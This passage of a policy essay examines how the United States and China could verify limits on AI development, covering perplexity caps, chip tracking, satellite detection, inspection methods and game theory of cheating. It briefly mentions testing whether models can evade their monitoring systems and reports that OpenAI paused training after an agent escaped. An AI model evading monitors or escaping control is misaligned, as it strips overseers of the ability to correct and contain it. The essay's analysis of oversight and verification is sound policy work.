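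Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In that second stage of training, developers reward a model for good answers, and it learns to solve scientific problems and write code. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

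| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that a limit would push companies to do even more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

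In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit. He found that among open models with equal perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores. A limit might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit left the companies no other way to improve them.

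Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of one in four. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.39, while a model that splits it into two equally difficult tokens has an average loss of 0.69 per token, though it predicts the word no better. Measuring loss per word or per character on the same text would fix this.

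Deliberate cheating is harder to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit on how low perplexity may go. An auditor would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If a company then broke the agreement, or a spy stole the methods, progress could jump. They still support the limit as a first standard that people could improve, provided a competent third party judged compliance.

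Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies. The combined measures would be a better guide to danger than a single number, but presidents would find them harder to negotiate. The two governments would have to agree on several tests, each with its own scoring, and either side could claim to have passed.

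An auditor could measure a model's perplexity by sending it text and receiving probabilities back, without seeing the weights or learning how the company trained it. This would be useful for an international agreement, though neither company has emphasized it. The text would have to be new so that the company couldn't prepare for it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the test exposes relatively little, although Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. But the auditor can test only the models that the company makes available, so someone would still have to check that a better one isn't running elsewhere.

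### What inspectors could find

Researchers have published many ways to define and check limits on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and sorted their methods by whether they track new chips, find hidden ones or check what known chips are doing. The proposals' strict caps on training ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

New chips are the easiest to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced ones, three companies make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that governments could introduce in about a year on where chips are, who has them and what they are used for. Avellar and Grunewald designed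 the checks to enforce American export controls but think they could also support an international agreement. China might not welcome a system with that origin, and it would also have to open Huawei's supply chain to inspectors.

Hidden chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that about 20.2 million advanced AI chips exist and that researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million to their owners. They think outsiders could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Those chips would have nearly as much computing power as Colossus 2, though they are probably scattered among many owners.

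Analysts can find large sites in satellite images by their cooling equipment, as Cottier and Bye did at Horinger. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has coolers like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If the two countries agreed on a cap of 10²⁶ operations, then two years later a 1,000-chip site could train a model as capable as those the cap was meant to prevent in 80 days, and satellites would probably miss it. The 10-megawatt result comes from one study of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site could probably conceal a larger one.

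Even if inspectors knew where every chip was, they would still have to work out what each one was doing. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Undeclared machines at known sites | Needs many people and leaves gaps between visits |
| Limits on the speed of links between chips | Attempts to join many chips for a large training run | New methods train models across slow links |
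| Devices that record network traffic | Undeclared work by a group of chips | Somebody still has to decide whether the work was allowed |
| Power meters and repeats of declared work | False reports of what the chips were doing | Repeating work uses computing power and may expose methods |
| Security features inside the chips | Forbidden uses, in great detail | Governments may have to replace older chips |

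*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection visits as possible today. It compares them to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors also keep accounts of nuclear material, take environmental samples and use cameras.

Most of the other methods need more work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the more effective ones need at least two years of development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a recording device that wouldn't require either country to trust the other. This matters because a Chinese inspector would be unlikely to trust an American chip to report American cheating.

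Because any of these methods could fail, the fuller proposals combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers, including security features in the chips and separate devices that monitor the chips from outside. Harack and colleagues, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a similar mixture in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the Oxford proposal includes surprise inspections, cameras, a register of chip locations, satellite images and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may do more than satellites to expose a small secret site.

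The Machine Intelligence Research Institute went furthest, with a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require governments to gather their AI chips into monitored sites. People could keep using existing chatbots, while slow links between the chips would help prevent large training runs. Monitoring would start at groups of 16 H100 chips, far too few for a satellite to find.

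The draft resembles the Baruch Plan in part. It would require every large group of chips to be at a monitored site, so an unregistered one would break the rules however it was used. This would solve much of the problem of telling forbidden uses from allowed ones, but governments would have to accept nearly as much intrusion as Stalin refused. If the number of operations needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, the ability that now needs 10²⁶ operations would also fit under the treaty's cap in about two and a half years, unless the treaty's restrictions on research worked too.

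Reinforcement learning makes the slow links less useful, because a model spends much of that stage producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. If Kaplan is right about where recent gains came from, inspectors could stop large pretraining runs and still miss much of the progress.

### Catching a cheat in time

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as a government expects to gain nothing on average by cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, illustrates this with invented values for a pause in AI development between two countries. Each country gets 2.5 points if both pause. A country that secretly continues gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if the other catches it and the race resumes. If *p* is the chance of being caught, cheating has no expected advantage when 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) is no more than 2.5, which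 requires *p* to be at least about 32%.

At that detection rate, two out of three attempts to cheat would still succeed. A president who thought a single success could lead to catastrophe would want a much higher rate.

Gan also shows why a pause becomes harder to maintain over time. Both countries keep buying chips, so a country that starts cheating later can train models faster. In his main example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up secretly if it started at the beginning of the pause, but less than 6 if it started two years in. The other country therefore has to detect cheating sooner and pay for more inspection. After about 19 months, inspection costs more than the pause is worth. If inspection cost twice as much, neither country would agree to a pause, and if it cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months.

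The dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, but the trend is convincing. A freeze on new chips would push the dates back, but China has more reason to refuse that limit than any other. Gan counts the expense of inspection but not the secrets it exposes, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. Including them would make agreement even harder.

Premise 6 therefore holds only for some limits. The United States and China could check a register of chips and a ban on very large undeclared data centres fairly soon, if both let inspectors in. They could not yet reliably check a limit on how capable a model is, and small secret projects will become more dangerous as algorithms improve. The incident channel avoids these difficulties because it sets no limits on AI.

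### When companies own the technology

Reagan could promise to destroy missiles because they belonged to his government. In August 1946, while Baruch's plan was still under discussion, Congress also gave the government ownership of the country's bomb material. The most advanced American AI models, however, belong to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A president who agreed with Xi to limit these models would have to make the companies comply, and they could challenge the limits in court or lobby Congress against them.

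Coe and Vaynman point out that inspections are less risky at civilian sites, where inspectors are less likely to come across military secrets, and in countries where the press already reports a good deal. A privately owned data centre should therefore be easier to open to inspectors than a missile base. But this advantage shrinks as armed forces buy more AI from private companies, and it is probably smaller in China, where the government controls the press and keeps much more about its companies secret.

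Inspections could also expose companies' valuable secrets. An inspector could save a Chinese competitor months of work by passing on how Anthropic trains its models, and American officials already accuse Chinese companies of copying. Recording devices might capture customers' medical records or legal papers. Inspectors from neutral countries would help a little, as would devices that report only whether a company has broken a rule.

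The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can overcome some of these obstacles. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants, and during surprise inspections a plant may cover equipment that has nothing to do with the treaty. American law lets the government obtain a warrant if an owner refuses an inspection. Chemical companies helped design the rules and largely supported the treaty, partly because they made little money from chemical weapons, whereas AI companies would be accepting limits on their main product.

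Some AI companies say they want limits. OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped, and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks in November, according to Faisal. Outsiders largely have to rely on the companies' own accounts of the pause and the delay. Competitors that agreed among themselves to hold back products could violate antitrust law, so they may need the government to impose the limits they ask for.

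To reassure Xi, an American president would first have to know what American companies were doing. For years outsiders overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used, and they learned of the error only because Anthropic chose to correct it. The safety auditors whom the White House wants developers to hire by 31 December could begin to reduce this reliance on companies' own disclosures. If auditors learned to confirm what a company had trained, and on which chips, American negotiators could offer China a tested method and ask for the same access to DeepSeek and Huawei.
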